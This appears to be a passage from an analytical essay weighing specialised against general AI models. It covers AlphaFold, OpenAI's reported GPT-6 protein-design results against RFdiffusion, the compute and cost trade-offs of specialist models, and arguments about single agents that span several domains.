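AlphaFold is much stronger evidence for training from scratch. Goldfeder and colleagues credit its accuracy to training and a network design made specifically for protein structure. Its input is also unusual. It works on sequences of amino acids, and learning to read contracts is unlikely to help with those. Belova and colleagues point to another condition, that developers could check AlphaFold's answers against structures measured in the laboratory. They note that the answers of DeepMind's systems for games and mathematical proofs could be checked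 too, but acknowledge that many domains have no such check.

A specialised protein model can also start from a general one. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a protein model whose output quality kept improving as prompts grew to as many as 64,000 tokens. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Accelerating life sciences research*, OpenAI started from a smaller version of GPT-4o to use the knowledge already in GPT models. This suggests OpenAI expected general training to help even with proteins, but measuring how much it helped would require a comparison with a similar model trained from scratch.

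### Protein design by a general model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect a specialist to outperform a general model at this kind of work.

In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19 per cent.

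Those two rates come from separate experiments, and success varied greatly between targets. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). An easier or harder set of targets could have changed the overall rate considerably. The result is also for a general model with tools, since specialised models did part of the work.

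GPT-6 did better at rewriting parts of existing proteins, which is an easier problem because the starting structures already work. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound the target.

On computed tests, general models beat some specialists and lost to others. In MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7 per cent of designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for the specialised RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. At predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, GPT-6.2 scored 93 per cent and the specialised DiffDock-L scored 50 per cent. But the GPT-6 models remained weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task.

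Some of these scores may reflect memorised test data, and OpenAI had warned when describing GPT-4b micro that computational tests of protein models are often of limited value. Even so, specialising in proteins no longer guarantees a model a better score on every protein task.

### Comparing at equal cost

QwQ-Med-3 uses far more computation when it votes than its size suggests. A standard language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so sixteen answers from a model with 32 billion weights take about as much computation as one answer of the same length from a model with 512 billion. Kansal and Jha's model got its main scores without voting, using about a thirty-seventh of that computation per token of answer. It is therefore better evidence that a specialist can run on little computation.

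QwQ-Med-3 took only about 160 processor-hours to train. That figure leaves out the training of QwQ, the generation of the 24,000 cases and the many years of expert work behind the medical graph. Dedhia and colleagues point out that law and banking have no standard graph of this kind, so developers in those fields would have to build one first.

In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition, the author bets that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one AGI on any real business or military objective, given the same data and computing power. The essay includes no measurements, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the networks share a base.

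Suppose that learning to read takes 100 units of computation and learning each domain takes 1. Training 1,000 specialists from scratch then takes 101,000 units, while making them from a common model takes 1,100. A single general model that learns all the domains also takes 1,100, if the domains neither help nor harm one another. In this example, specialising a common model needs as much training computation as building the general model, so any saving has to come from running a smaller model.

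Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how many questions the specialist answers. If it costs $20,000 to build and test, and saves four cents per question, it pays for itself after 500,000 questions. A large call centre could reach that number fairly quickly. A clinic that asks 50 questions a day would take about 27 years, and would surely replace both models before then.

Private data can also justify a specialist. Belova and colleagues note that hospitals, law firms and engineering companies hold valuable documents that they never publish, so no general model has learned from them. A general model with tools can still search those documents if their owner allows it. A specialist has a clearer advantage when the documents must stay on the owner's computers and only a small model will run there, or when the documents show a way of working that is hard to look up. The owner also needs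 enough good examples, because training on poor ones can make a model worse.

### Work that crosses domains

Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *NGENT*, argue for joining many domains in one agent because people who need several kinds of help now have to switch between systems, coordinating separate agents takes effort, and those agents may adapt poorly to new situations. They think one agent is feasible because the same type of network, the transformer, now handles text, images and robot control. They acknowledge the success of specialists such as AlphaGo, which plays only Go, but argue that a general agent need not sacrifice performance in any domain. The evidence on negative transfer shows that developers can't assume this.

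One experiment combined only two skills, acting as a helpful assistant and role-playing a character. The combined model scored 3.94 for conversation on a role-playing test, while the best role-playing specialist scored 3.80. It also beat an ordinarily fine-tuned version of the same model on mathematics problems, 74.0 to 70.8, but scored about a point lower than that version on two tests of general knowledge. These results are encouraging for two closely related skills, but they are weak evidence about combining medicine with law, or either with robotics.

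The practical case for a general model is strongest when nobody can tell in advance which expertise a request needs. A general model doesn't rely on a router, which could send a medical question with a legal side only to a medical specialist. Belova and colleagues recognise that specialists that exchange ordinary text may duplicate work, start from inconsistent assumptions or leave disagreements unresolved. They propose agreed formats and a separate checking stage, which would reduce these problems but make each answer more expensive.

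The protein experiment suggests another arrangement, in which a general model manages the task and specialised models do the steps they are better at. For the hospital's missed drug interaction, a general model could work through the facts and liability, and ask a specialised medical model to check the interaction. It would still have to recognise when it needed the specialist. None of these studies compares such a system with a society of specialists, or with the general model alone, on questions that need two professions.
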